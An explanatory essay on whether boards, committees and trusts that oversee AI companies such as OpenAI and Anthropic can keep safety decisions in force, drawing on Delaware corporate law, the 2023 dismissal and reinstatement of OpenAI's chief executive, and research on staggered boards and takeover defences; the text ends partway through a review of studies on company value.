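# Can AI oversight boards hold safety decisions under pressure? Evidence from takeover defences and corporate control

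## Who can overrule a safety decision inside an AI company

Some companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have given a small group the power to stop or slow their work on safety grounds. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company can halt a model's release. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the directors. Both are oversight bodies, meaning boards, committees, trusts or foundations with formal power over an AI company's safety decisions or over who makes them.

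*The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) traces both arrangements to the same worry, that a company focused only on profit will make unsafe choices when they bring in more money. An oversight body is therefore most useful when it disagrees with people who have power of their own. Whether its decisions then hold depends partly on company law and partly on pressures that company law barely regulates.

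### The parts of a company

A corporation's shareholders own it, its directors govern it, and its managers (the chief executive and other officers) run it from day to day. Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who do. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental matters, such as mergers, but they cannot order the board to release a product. The managers get their power from the board, which in most companies appoints and can dismiss the chief executive.

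A company's rules are in its charter and its bylaws. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document and sets the company's purpose and the rights attached to its shares. The bylaws cover more routine matters, such as the number of directors and how meetings are run. The charter is harder to change because, under the Delaware Code, the board must propose an amendment and the shareholders must then approve it.

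A company's charter can create several classes of shares and give one class more votes than another, or the sole right to elect certain directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes five classes. Ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each, while Class T stock has no economic rights and exists to elect and remove most of the board.

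Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone who manages other people's affairs. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* names two, loyalty and care. Roughly, directors must put the company's interest before their own and inform themselves before they decide. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to the business decisions of directors who do both.

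Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other interests only so far as doing so serves the shareholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's note on a recent case. A halt on safety grounds could meet this standard, since a dangerous model can bring lawsuits and drive away customers, but the board would have to defend it as good for shareholders.

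OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic have both chosen a looser form, the public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those affected by its conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that no court had ruled on these directors' duties until 29 July 2026. In that case, a PBC that needed money had borrowed from two existing investors on terms that would let them raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value for its shareholders. The court held that PBC directors cannot make that their only aim, and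 it dismissed the claims.

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, an informed director with no conflict of interest satisfies the duty to balance unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. These protections apply whether the board halts a dangerous model or releases it. PBC status allows directors to put safety first but does not require it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives a similar reason for adding a trust, which is that PBC status alone does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders.

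### What each kind of body can do about a release

Suppose a company has finished training a new model, and tests point to a serious danger that the safeguards do not remove. An oversight body halts the release. The chief executive thinks the danger is smaller than the tests indicate, the staff want to see their work in use, and the investors fear that a competitor will release its model first.

If the oversight body is the company's board of directors, it has about as much power as company law can give. It can order managers not to release the model and can dismiss a chief executive who disobeys. But the shareholders who want the model released usually choose the directors.

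A board committee has whatever part of the board's power the bylaws or a board resolution give it. Within that remit, it can bind the company. It cannot change the bylaws or approve anything that needs a shareholder vote, and a board that grants power by resolution can usually revoke it the same way. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is unusual because it belongs to the foundation's board, not the company's. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between the state and OpenAI, confirms that the SSC can halt a release even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit it. A contract between the foundation and the company extends that power to the company.

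A controlling trust or foundation is outside the company and holds shares that let it elect directors. Unless a contract or the charter gives it more power, it cannot itself stop a release and can only elect directors who will, which is slow. But ordinary shareholders cannot easily punish the trustees, because they do not elect them.

An advisory ethics board can recommend a halt and, if the company ignores it, protest or resign. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of the advisory ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them. Because an advisory board has no formal power to overrule the company, it is an oversight body only in a loose sense.

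A body that does have power holds a decision if it keeps it in force for as long as it judges the decision right, while others try to reverse it. The body has still held its decision if it lifts a halt because new tests show that the danger is small, but not if it still believes in the danger and lifts the halt because half the engineers have threatened to leave. Outsiders may struggle to distinguish these cases, since members who give way will rarely name pressure as the reason.

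### Four ways to defeat the halt

The most direct way to overrule an oversight board is to replace its members. In Delaware, holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove a director at any time without giving a reason. Managers and fellow directors do not have this power, a rule the Court of Chancery repeated in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. If directors serve staggered terms, however, shareholders need a cause, such as misconduct, to remove one early, unless the charter provides otherwise. If a particular class of shares elects a director, only holders of that class can remove that director without cause.

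Opponents can also change the rules around the members, or outvote them, without removing them. A board might shrink a committee's remit, add seats, or propose a new charter to the shareholders. By default, a majority of directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three directors on a board of nine can carry a vote if only five attend. A charter can set higher thresholds or reserve a decision for the holders of special shares. Even then, a large enough coalition may get its way. According to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

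An oversight body that is kept uninformed may never order a halt in the first place. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that OpenAI's chief executive or a designated alternate ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal advisory group has assessed the risks. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can intervene, but it must learn enough, in time, to see a reason to. At Anthropic, Stokel-Walker found, the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on a release. Delaware law gives directors little reason to seek more information than they are given. It fully protects those who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them, so directors who read only what managers supply will not usually have breached any duty.

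The last method leaves the members their seats, rules and information, but makes the consequences of standing by the decision too severe for them to accept. Staff can threaten to resign together, investors can withhold money, and a large business partner can offer the staff new jobs. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and then reinstated him under this kind of pressure, although no shareholder could vote to remove the board. Insulation, meaning any rule that makes a body's members harder to remove, outvote, bypass or punish, works best against replacement and rule changes, and much less well against a mass resignation.

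### Formal and real authority

The standard economic account, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, someone can have formal authority without real authority when others are better informed.

The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who proposes projects. In the running example the oversight body is the principal and the managers are the agent. Each side must spend effort to learn what the possible projects would bring. The body succeeds with probability E and the managers with probability e. When the body is informed, it picks the project it likes best. When it is not, it accepts whatever the managers recommend, because choosing blind would be worse. Its expected payoff is

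EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is the value to the body of its favourite project, α is the fraction of that value it can expect from the managers' favourite, and g(E) is the cost of looking into the matter. An α close to 1 means that the two sides want nearly the same thing.

In one example, the body finds out for itself in one case out of five (E = 0.2), and the managers know what they are proposing in nine out of ten (e = 0.9). The managers' recommendation then decides the outcome with probability (1 − E)e, or 72% of the time, although they have no formal right to decide. The body, which has formal authority over every release, has real authority over only one in five.

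In the model, a principal who trusts the agent more investigates less. Overload and urgency also shift control to the agent, and a part-time committee facing a launch date has both problems. A subordinate volunteers information only if β is greater than e, where β is the fraction of his own best outcome that he can expect when the principal chooses, and e is the probability that he is informed himself. Managers who know their AI system well, and who expect the oversight body to choose against them, therefore do better by telling it little.

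In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal rubber-stamps because even a project she would not have chosen is better for her than no project. This assumption fits a safety body badly, since a body that fears a catastrophe may well prefer no release to a release it cannot judge. Aghion and Tirole also consider a variant in which one of the plausible projects would harm the principal. If the agent can prove what he knows, she can withhold consent until he rules that project out, so her formal authority is worth something even when she starts out ignorant. This suggests that the default matters a good deal, because members have more real authority where a model stays unreleased until they approve it than where it is released unless they object.

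### What takeover defences can show

AI companies have had too few open fights over safety decisions for statistical study. Corporate finance has a much longer record of a similar conflict. In a hostile takeover, a bidder offers shareholders more than the market price for their shares, most shareholders want to accept, and the board refuses. Since the 1980s, boards have had devices that help them resist such bids. A staggered board, whose members come up for election in different years, prevents a bidder from replacing the majority at a single election. A poison pill lets all other shareholders buy discounted stock once one holder passes a set stake, which dilutes that holder. Researchers have studied for some forty years whether such devices work and what they cost.

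Aghion and Tirole give a reason to think that the two conflicts share a structure. They treat a takeover, or a contested election of directors, as a way for a principal to take back, at a cost c, authority it has delegated to an agent. Here the owners are the principal and the board is the agent. The owners overrule the board only if they would gain more than c by doing so. A takeover defence raises c, as would a rule that protects an oversight body, but neither makes a decision irreversible. How high c has to be to protect a decision depends on what its opponents stand to gain, and the release of a leading company's next model can be worth a great deal to them.

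Using these devices for a social purpose also predates the AI companies' arrangements. In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described "amoral drift". A bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by dropping a costly social commitment. Each small shareholder might prefer that the company keep the commitment, but sells because one holding will not decide the outcome. Boards anticipate this and drop the commitment themselves. The remedies that Hart and Zingales discuss include dual-class shares, which carry unequal votes for the same economic stake, and boards modelled on those of charitable foundations. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the concept to OpenAI and Anthropic.

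Takeover defences usually protect managers as well as directors, since a successful bidder can replace both. An oversight body also needs protection from the managers, and a device that keeps outsiders away may only make the chief executive more secure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the main threat to an AI company's mission comes from "superstakeholders", meaning staff and suppliers with a large stake in future profits, and that weakening the ordinary shareholders does nothing to restrain this group.

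Most of the studies also measure share value, often through Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets (in practice usually their book value). This is the wrong measure for judging safety decisions, because halting a valuable model would probably lower the share price whether or not the halt was wise. A finding that a device reduces value therefore doesn't show whether a board is protecting the public or itself. McDonnell and Rozenshtein note a similar gap in research on foundation-owned companies, which has less evidence on social performance than on financial performance. Findings on whether a device keeps a board's refusal in force are easier to apply here, because they depend less on the board's reasons for refusing.

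## How staff and investors made OpenAI's board reverse itself

The best-documented attempt by an AI company's oversight body to stick to a decision lasted five days. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving. Much of the detail became public because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, later sued the company and its leaders. According to Fortune (2026), he alleged that they had turned to making money without his knowledge. The main participants testified under oath, in depositions and at a trial in California in spring 2026.

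### Five days in November

In 2023, before OpenAI changed its structure, its board governed a non-profit that controlled the profit-making company where the staff worked. Investors had a claim on the company's profits but no vote on who sat on the board. Under the non-profit's bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director in writing, without a meeting or prior warning.

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Three other directors had left earlier that year. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible while most of the board was friendly to Altman.

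At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct. He sent it only to them, because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to make the discussions disappear. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Altman the next day, minutes before he lost the job, and also removed Brockman from the board. Their public statement gave little explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

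Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours. Other executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Several investors also pressed for Altman's return, and the directors spent the weekend negotiating over it. On Sunday they instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati, who by then was trying to bring Altman back. The directors said they stood by their decision to remove Altman.

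Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing capacity, responded by offering to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else at the company. On Monday most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. By one count, 745 of 770 employees signed, while Field gives a figure above 750. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, although he had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier. According to Calcalist, he testified that he felt the company "would be destroyed" otherwise.

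The board agreed to reinstate Altman on Tuesday 21 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. The departing directors won some concessions. Neither Altman nor Brockman returned to the board at once, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. The investigation ended in March 2024, when the new board declared full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat.

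### Safety or trust

How much these events reveal about safety decisions depends on why the directors acted. The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. According to that summary, WilmerHale concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not oblige them to remove him.

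Some later testimony supports the same conclusion. Murati complained that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). In her deposition, she described her concerns as "completely management related".

Safety was nevertheless part of the dispute. Murati also testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers thought a forthcoming model did not need a review by the internal safety board, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Sutskever included the episode in his memo, but he conceded in his deposition that he had heard about it second-hand and did not know whether the review had taken place. According to Republic World, he said at the trial that Altman's conduct did not help with any grand goal, including creating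 safe artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). Toner and McCauley had objected to Altman's "resistance to thorough oversight" in a joint statement, which Techlife News quotes in *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024).

These accounts are compatible. Aghion and Tirole's model shows how heavily a part-time board relies on what managers tell it, and directors who distrust their chief executive cannot rely on his assurances about safety either. But the decision the directors tried and failed to uphold was to replace the chief executive. They did not order a halt or tell the public or the staff that any model was dangerous. An oversight body might also need to replace a chief executive who defied a halt.

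### Why secure seats did not save the decision

OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, which would have left the directors in charge of a company with almost no employees. The directors' protection from removal was already close to the maximum, because no shareholder could vote them out. Staggered terms would not have helped, because there was no shareholder election to delay, and neither would a poison pill, because nobody was trying to buy control.

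*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) examines why employees have this kind of power. Earlier economists had mostly explained power inside a company by ownership, since whoever owns a machine decides who may use it. Rajan and Zingales add access, the opportunity to work with a critical resource, which can be a machine, an idea or a person. Access gives an employee no legal rights over the resource, but it lets her develop skills that make the resource more productive, and she can take those skills elsewhere.

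Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, illustrate the theory with the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. When institutional investors tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay, he left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. They were used to working with him and would have been much less productive otherwise, so his talent also gave him a hold over their skills and business. The investors kept all their legal rights, but a sizeable part of the agency had gone.

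OpenAI's non-profit controlled the company's name, code and contracts. But OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had a licence to its existing technology. The board could not give Microsoft the staff, who knew how to build the next model and were used to working together. If they had joined Microsoft, it could have used its existing rights to continue much of OpenAI's work under another name.

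This explains why the staff had power, but not why they used it to help their chief executive. Pagano and Volpin (2005), in *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control*, show why employees and managers may unite against a takeover. In their model, a manager owns a fraction β of the company's shares. Close supervision of the staff would save the company δ in wages, and the manager's share of that saving would be βδ. Loose supervision gives him a quieter life, which he values at b. If b is greater than βδ, he prefers loose supervision and high wages, because the other shareholders bear most of the cost. A bidder who gains control will own a larger stake and have more reason to cut wages, so the employees want the manager to stay.

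Employees who own shares can help the manager by refusing to sell to the bidder. Those without shares can campaign, which raises the bidder's cost from c to c(1 + ε), where ε is the intensity of the campaign. Campaigning costs the employees lε, where l measures how costly it is for them to protest. Suppose a takeover would cost the bidder 2 and bring in 3. To stop it, the employees must raise the cost by half, so ε is 0.5. They will do so if they would otherwise lose wages worth more than 0.5l. Pagano and Volpin cite the German steelmaker Krupp-Hoesch, which announced a hostile bid for its rival Thyssen in March 1997. Unions, politicians and the media joined in protests over the following two weeks, and Krupp withdrew the bid.

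At OpenAI the board was in the bidder's position because it was trying to displace the manager. Altman held no direct stake in the company, so β was close to zero, and the model predicts an alliance in that case. The staff's shares gave them no vote over the board, so they had to campaign. Microsoft's offer lowered l by removing much of the risk of unemployment. The comparison is loose in one respect, because employees in the model are protecting high wages and light supervision, while OpenAI's staff had shares that many of them expected to lose value without Altman.

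Statistical studies of employee share ownership support the idea that employees and managers form an alliance. Pagano and Volpin cite an estimate by the economist Joshua Rauh that each additional 1% of a company in employees' hands makes a takeover less likely by up to two percentage points. *Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions* finds that, among companies whose managers had bought other businesses to build an empire, those with large employee shareholdings were less likely to receive a takeover bid in the next three years. Both findings concern employees who can vote or sell shares, so they are evidence that employees protect managers, but they do not show that threatening to walk out works.

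### When a threat to leave is credible

Directors have little reason to believe staff who threaten to resign unless those staff have somewhere to go. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that within 24 hours of the dismissal his company had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. California, where OpenAI is based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

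Toner testified that the offer made the staff's threat much more credible and "changed the calculus" on how the directors could best pursue the non-profit's mission, according to California Insider. The second effect may matter more for a safety body. Directors who think a company's work is dangerous might accept its collapse, but they gain much less by standing firm if the same people will do the same work for a new employer they cannot control.

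The new employer must also replace what the staff would give up, which few companies could afford. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft estimated the cost of taking on Altman and his colleagues at nearly $25 billion. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion. Even the lower estimate is more than a quarter of the $86 billion at which investors then valued OpenAI. It comes to about $32 million for each of 770 employees, though the leaders would presumably have received far more than the average.

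The $86 billion valuation came from a pending deal, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, in which employees could sell some of their shares. The dismissal put that sale at risk. Shares normally discourage people from leaving, especially if they vest over time, so that employees must stay to earn them. Rajan and Zingales describe delayed vesting as a kind of glue. But shares are a reason to stay only while people expect them to be worth something. Once OpenAI's staff had heard from their own executives that the company would not survive without Altman, and had an alternative offer from Microsoft, their shares became a reason to fight the board.

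A threat to resign also depends on coordination. An engineer who resigns alone gives up unvested shares and changes nothing. If nearly everyone resigns, anyone who stays is left with shares in a company that has almost no staff. Each person's best choice therefore depends on what the others will do, and a letter with hundreds of signatures makes that visible. Rajan and Zingales similarly observe that when a business's value depends on how many people take part, distributing shares widely helps keep the participants together, but a single mistake can give competitors an opportunity.

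Fewer employees would probably have left than signed the letter. Signing carried little risk once most colleagues had signed, and Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The board gave in before the threat was tested. It is also impossible to separate the effects of Microsoft's offer, the letter and Sutskever's change of side, since all three came within about a day. Before the letter went to the board, Murati had texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit.

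### Investors who also supply the computing

Investors can put similar pressure on a board by withholding money or computing capacity. Sutskever explained OpenAI's need for both at the trial: "If there's no funding, there is no big computer" (*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*). Quartz (2026) reports that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Microsoft also supplied the computers, so a break would have threatened both OpenAI's funding and its ability to train and run models.

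Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. But he acknowledged internal messages in which he vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others, according to California Insider. Microsoft had no formal right to choose any of them, but it had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over the board's membership.

Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce capacity from its own AI teams, GeekWire reports. Cutting OpenAI off would have put Microsoft's own products at risk. Hiring the staff was safer because Microsoft would keep their expertise whatever the board did. According to Courthouse News, Nadella also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining a rival such as Google.

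The leading AI companies still get much of their money and computing capacity from the same firms. OpenAI lost an estimated $9 billion in 2025. In 2026 Microsoft owned about 23% of OpenAI, slightly more than OpenAI's foundation did. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. In the same deal, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chip designer Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion.

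A company with commitments like these needs growing revenue to pay for them, so a long halt could leave it short of money even if no investor made a threat. Using several suppliers reduces the power of each one, but it would not help much if they all objected to the same halt.

### What might have changed the outcome

The directors could have explained themselves better. Nadella testified that he never got clear answers about their reasons, and the staff had little information to weigh against their executives' warnings. But the directors may not have had a case they could publish. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked Murati's accounts with the other people involved, because it "didn't occur" to him. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's side.

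A longer inquiry would have raised the chance that Altman heard of it and organised against the directors first. A halt on safety grounds may be easier to defend, since an oversight board can show test results to staff rather than rely on confidential complaints about a colleague.

The directors also misjudged the staff. Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly either way, and WilmerHale found that the board had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company. A committed successor could have helped. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and her public support might have persuaded many employees that the board had good reasons. But Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to legitimise the decision before she would serve. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". By the time the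 directors turned to Shear, an outsider, the staff had reason to think the board had no plan.

Different terms for the staff's shares might have weakened the threat, but probably not enough. Slower vesting would have made leaving more expensive for employees, but Microsoft was prepared to cover very large losses. Slower vesting would also have given employees more to lose if the company declined. Guaranteeing that the share sale would go ahead under any chief executive would have addressed their immediate worry, but the board could not have promised this without the buyers' agreement.

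Outside allies could have mattered more, since Microsoft's offer did so much to weaken the board's position. WilmerHale found that the directors gave key stakeholders no advance notice of the dismissal. The directors discussed a merger with Anthropic only after the dismissal. Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but Sutskever testified that the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. He remembered the other directors being much more supportive of the merger than he was. Toner disputes this and denies arranging the call with Anthropic, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

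An agreement with Microsoft made long before the crisis might have helped the board more. Microsoft could have promised, for example, to keep supplying computing capacity after a safety decision and not to recruit OpenAI's staff for some months. Competition law restricts promises not to hire, and other companies could still have made offers. But a rival would have needed time to arrange jobs for 770 people, and the directors could have used that time to make their case.

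## Staggered terms: how they delay removal and what the studies found

Staggered terms give directors time against voters, who must win more than one annual election to replace the majority. A promise from Microsoft would have given OpenAI's directors time against a different threat, a rival offer of jobs. Researchers broadly agree that staggering helps a board hold out, but they have argued for more than twenty years about its effect on company value.

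### Counting the elections

Every seat on a Delaware board is ordinarily up for election at each annual meeting. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a company divide its directors into two or three groups instead, with one group's terms ending each year. With three groups, each director serves a three-year term.

Suppose a board of seven, split into groups of three, two and two, has halted a model that most shareholders want released. The shareholders need four seats for a majority. At the first annual meeting they can replace at most three directors, so the directors who ordered the halt still outnumber the newcomers four to three. At the second meeting the shareholders win two more seats and take control. If a group of two comes up first, the shareholders win two seats at the first meeting and have at least four after the second, so they still need two elections.

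Opponents who organise just before an annual meeting need about a year to win both elections, and those who have just missed a meeting need about two. In general, winning k elections takes between k − 1 and k years. A Delaware company can leave up to thirteen months between meetings, which is longer than most hostile bidders will keep an offer open, according to *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017).

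A five-member board with one seat up for election each year can hold out longer. Its opponents need three seats, so they must win three elections, which takes two to three years. An ordinary Delaware board cannot use this timetable, because the law allows directors to be divided into no more than three groups. But a charter can let one class of shares elect directors for whatever term it states, and a trust can set its trustees' terms in its founding agreement.

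Staggering protects a board better than long terms alone would. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, compare it with a hypothetical guarantee of three years for every director, which the law does not permit. If all seven terms ran together, opponents who appeared near the end of the third year would need to win only one election, and it would be soon. Against a staggered board they always need at least a year and two victories, and they have to keep their coalition together between the two votes. Shareholders who want a model released this spring may change their minds by next spring, perhaps because a competitor's model has caused an accident or the halted model is out of date. A takeover bidder must also commit to a price for all that time.

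### Ways around the timetable

Staggered elections do little to protect directors if shareholders can dismiss them between elections. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore call a staggered board "effective" only if the charter establishes it, shareholders can remove directors only for cause, and shareholders cannot add seats and fill them. The charter matters because shareholders can repeal a bylaw without the board's consent. When all three conditions hold, a bidder must win control of the board before it can end the staggered terms.

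Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Vaalco Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2016) explains that a Delaware company can bar shareholders from removing directors without cause only if it has a staggered board or cumulative voting, which lets shareholders pool all their votes on one candidate. In a 2015 case about the oil company VAALCO, the Court of Chancery struck down such a bar because the company had neither. An AI company that wants to protect its directors from removal without cause must therefore usually stagger their terms.

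Opponents can get around staggered terms by adding seats to the board and filling them. On a board of seven, adding eight seats would immediately give them a majority, with eight of the fifteen seats. If they had already won three seats at one election, they would need only two new ones to hold five of nine. Shareholders can add seats by amending the bylaws, unless the charter fixes the number.

Vacancies can also change who controls a board. Delaware's default rule lets the remaining directors fill empty seats, so opponents cannot get in that way without allies on the board. The rule favours whichever side has more of the remaining seats. Before Anthropic listed its shares, its trust elected four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the four resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had not appointed a replacement by 7 October. The trust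 lost its majority without losing a vote, because it had elected only three of the six remaining directors and the chief executive could break a tie.

Opponents of a staggered board can also try to bring the next election forward. In 2010 Air Products made a hostile bid for Airgas, another industrial gas supplier, which had nine directors in three groups. At the annual meeting that September, Airgas's shareholders elected three Air Products nominees and passed a bylaw that moved the next annual meeting to January, which would have cut the wait for a second election from a year to four months. The Delaware Court of Chancery upheld the bylaw in October, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling in November because the bylaw cut short the terms of directors whom shareholders could remove early only with a two-thirds majority.

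The three newcomers then agreed with their new colleagues that Air Products' final offer was too low. A staggered board therefore gives the existing directors time to persuade new members as well as time to wait. However, Bebchuk and colleagues argue that old and new directors rarely work well together after a hostile contest, and they cite the medical device company Circon. General Victor Krulak, who had joined its board as a dissident, reportedly invited a fellow dissident to use his nickname, "Brute", but introduced himself to the existing directors as General Krulak. On an AI company's board, the first lost election would similarly give opponents of a halt seats, access to the test results and a vote on everything else the board decides.

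### How often boards held out

Bebchuk and colleagues collected all the hostile bids made against American companies from 1996 to 2000 and compared targets with and without an effective staggered board. Not one bidder won control of an effectively staggered board through elections. For the average target in their data, they estimated these chances:

| Outcome of the bid | Without an effective staggered board | With an effective staggered board |
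|---|---|---|
| Target stayed independent | 34% | 61% |
| First bidder bought the target | 34% | 14% |
| Another buyer bought the target | 32% | 25% |

The comparison may be biased because companies chose whether to stagger their boards and bidders chose their targets. Companies with staggered boards may have had directors who were more determined to refuse bids anyway, which would make staggering look more powerful than it is. Bidders that attacked these companies presumably had some reason to expect success, and the data leave out the bidders that never tried, which would make staggering look weaker than it is.

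Even with an effective staggered board, 39% of targets lost their independence, although no bidder had outvoted their directors. Some of these directors no doubt thought the price was fair. Others may have found it too uncomfortable to keep refusing, with angry shareholders and a year of uncertainty ahead. All of them still had the legal power to refuse when they agreed to sell.

The estimates also depend on a second device, the poison pill, which stops a bidder from buying a controlling stake while it waits for the elections. Bebchuk and colleagues consider a staggered board ineffective without one, since directors are unlikely to keep resisting someone who already owns most of the stock. This makes the evidence harder to apply to AI companies. Shareholders who want a model released already own their votes, so a safety board that defies them is in much the same position as a target board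 without a pill. It can legally wait out both elections, but the 61% figure does not show that it would.

Shareholders whose companies stayed independent ended up substantially worse off than if the board had accepted the bid, and higher offers for the companies that sold did not make up for these losses. Bebchuk and colleagues estimate that effective staggered boards reduced the expected returns of shareholders in targeted companies by 8–10%. They proposed that a board that loses one election over a bid should no longer be able to block that bid with a pill.

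Two published replies mainly discussed what to conclude from the findings. Gordon, in *Takeover Defenses Work. Is That Such a Bad Thing?*, asked whether anyone should be shocked that the defences did what companies had adopted them to do. Bainbridge, in *Director Primacy in Corporate Takeovers*, accepted that the data link the spread of staggered boards to their use against takeovers, but questioned the proposed remedy, which Delaware's courts did not adopt. In a safety dispute, the remedy would have limited a staggered board's protection to a single election.

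### The dispute over company value

Most later studies examined whether staggered boards lower the value of listed companies in general, not just those that had received hostile bids. Share value is a poor guide to safety decisions, but it affects how willing investors are to tolerate a staggered board.

In *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005), Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen compared large American companies between 1995 and 2002. Companies with staggered boards had a lower market value relative to their assets (Tobin's Q), after allowing for other differences. The association was stronger when the charter established the staggered board than when the bylaws did. Shareholders can repeal a bylaw, so this is what one would expect if the protection itself reduced value.

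Comparing companies cannot easily show whether staggered boards lower share prices or low share prices lead companies to stagger their boards. Directors of a company with a low share price have more reason to fear a bid, and so more reason to want a staggered board. *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders*, by Bebchuk, Cohen and Charles Wang, uses the two Airgas rulings to get around this problem. The October ruling weakened staggered boards, and the November ruling reversed this a few weeks later. Companies had no time to change their boards in between, so any movement in their share prices should reflect what investors thought of staggered boards.

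The rulings also mattered more to companies that normally hold their annual meetings in the autumn, because moving the next meeting to January brings the second election forward by many months. The move makes little difference to companies that already meet early in the year. In the version Cohen and Wang published in 2013, the shares of the more exposed companies did relatively well after the first ruling and relatively badly after the second. Investors apparently thought staggered boards reduced value.

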